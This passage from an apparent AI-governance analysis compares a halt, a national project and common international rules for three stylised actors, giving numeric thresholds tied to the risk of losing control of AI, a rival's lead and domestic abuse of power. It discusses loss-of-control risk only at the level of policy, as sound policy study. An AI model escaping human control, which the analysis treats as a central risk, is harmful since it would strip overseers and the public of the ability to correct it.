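| Loss from a halt | **32.0** | 29.8 | 13.6 |

The person who mainly fears losing control chooses a halt, and would still prefer it to a national project if the halt had only a 10% chance of holding. The length of the lead hardly matters to this person, since it would have to exceed five years to make a national project the better choice. The choice depends most on this person's estimate of the risk of losing control. If that estimate were below about 24% instead of 50%, common rules would be better than a halt.

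Someone who mainly fears a rival's victory chooses a national project. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, calls the underlying belief in a decisive advantage the "dominance doctrine". Anthropic warns that an authoritarian lead could allow large-scale automated repression. Verification could change this person's mind, because common rules would be better if an agreement had more than about an 85% chance of holding. Even someone who wants to race now therefore has a reason to support research on inspections.

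The person who mainly fears abuse of power at home agrees with the second person about the risk, the safety work and the lead, but chooses common rules. This choice depends most on how much harm they expect from a national project's leaders. If that were below about 5 points instead of 25, the national project would be better. Shared control with other states might reduce the harm that far, but only if those states could still stop the project after it had become the most powerful organisation in the world.
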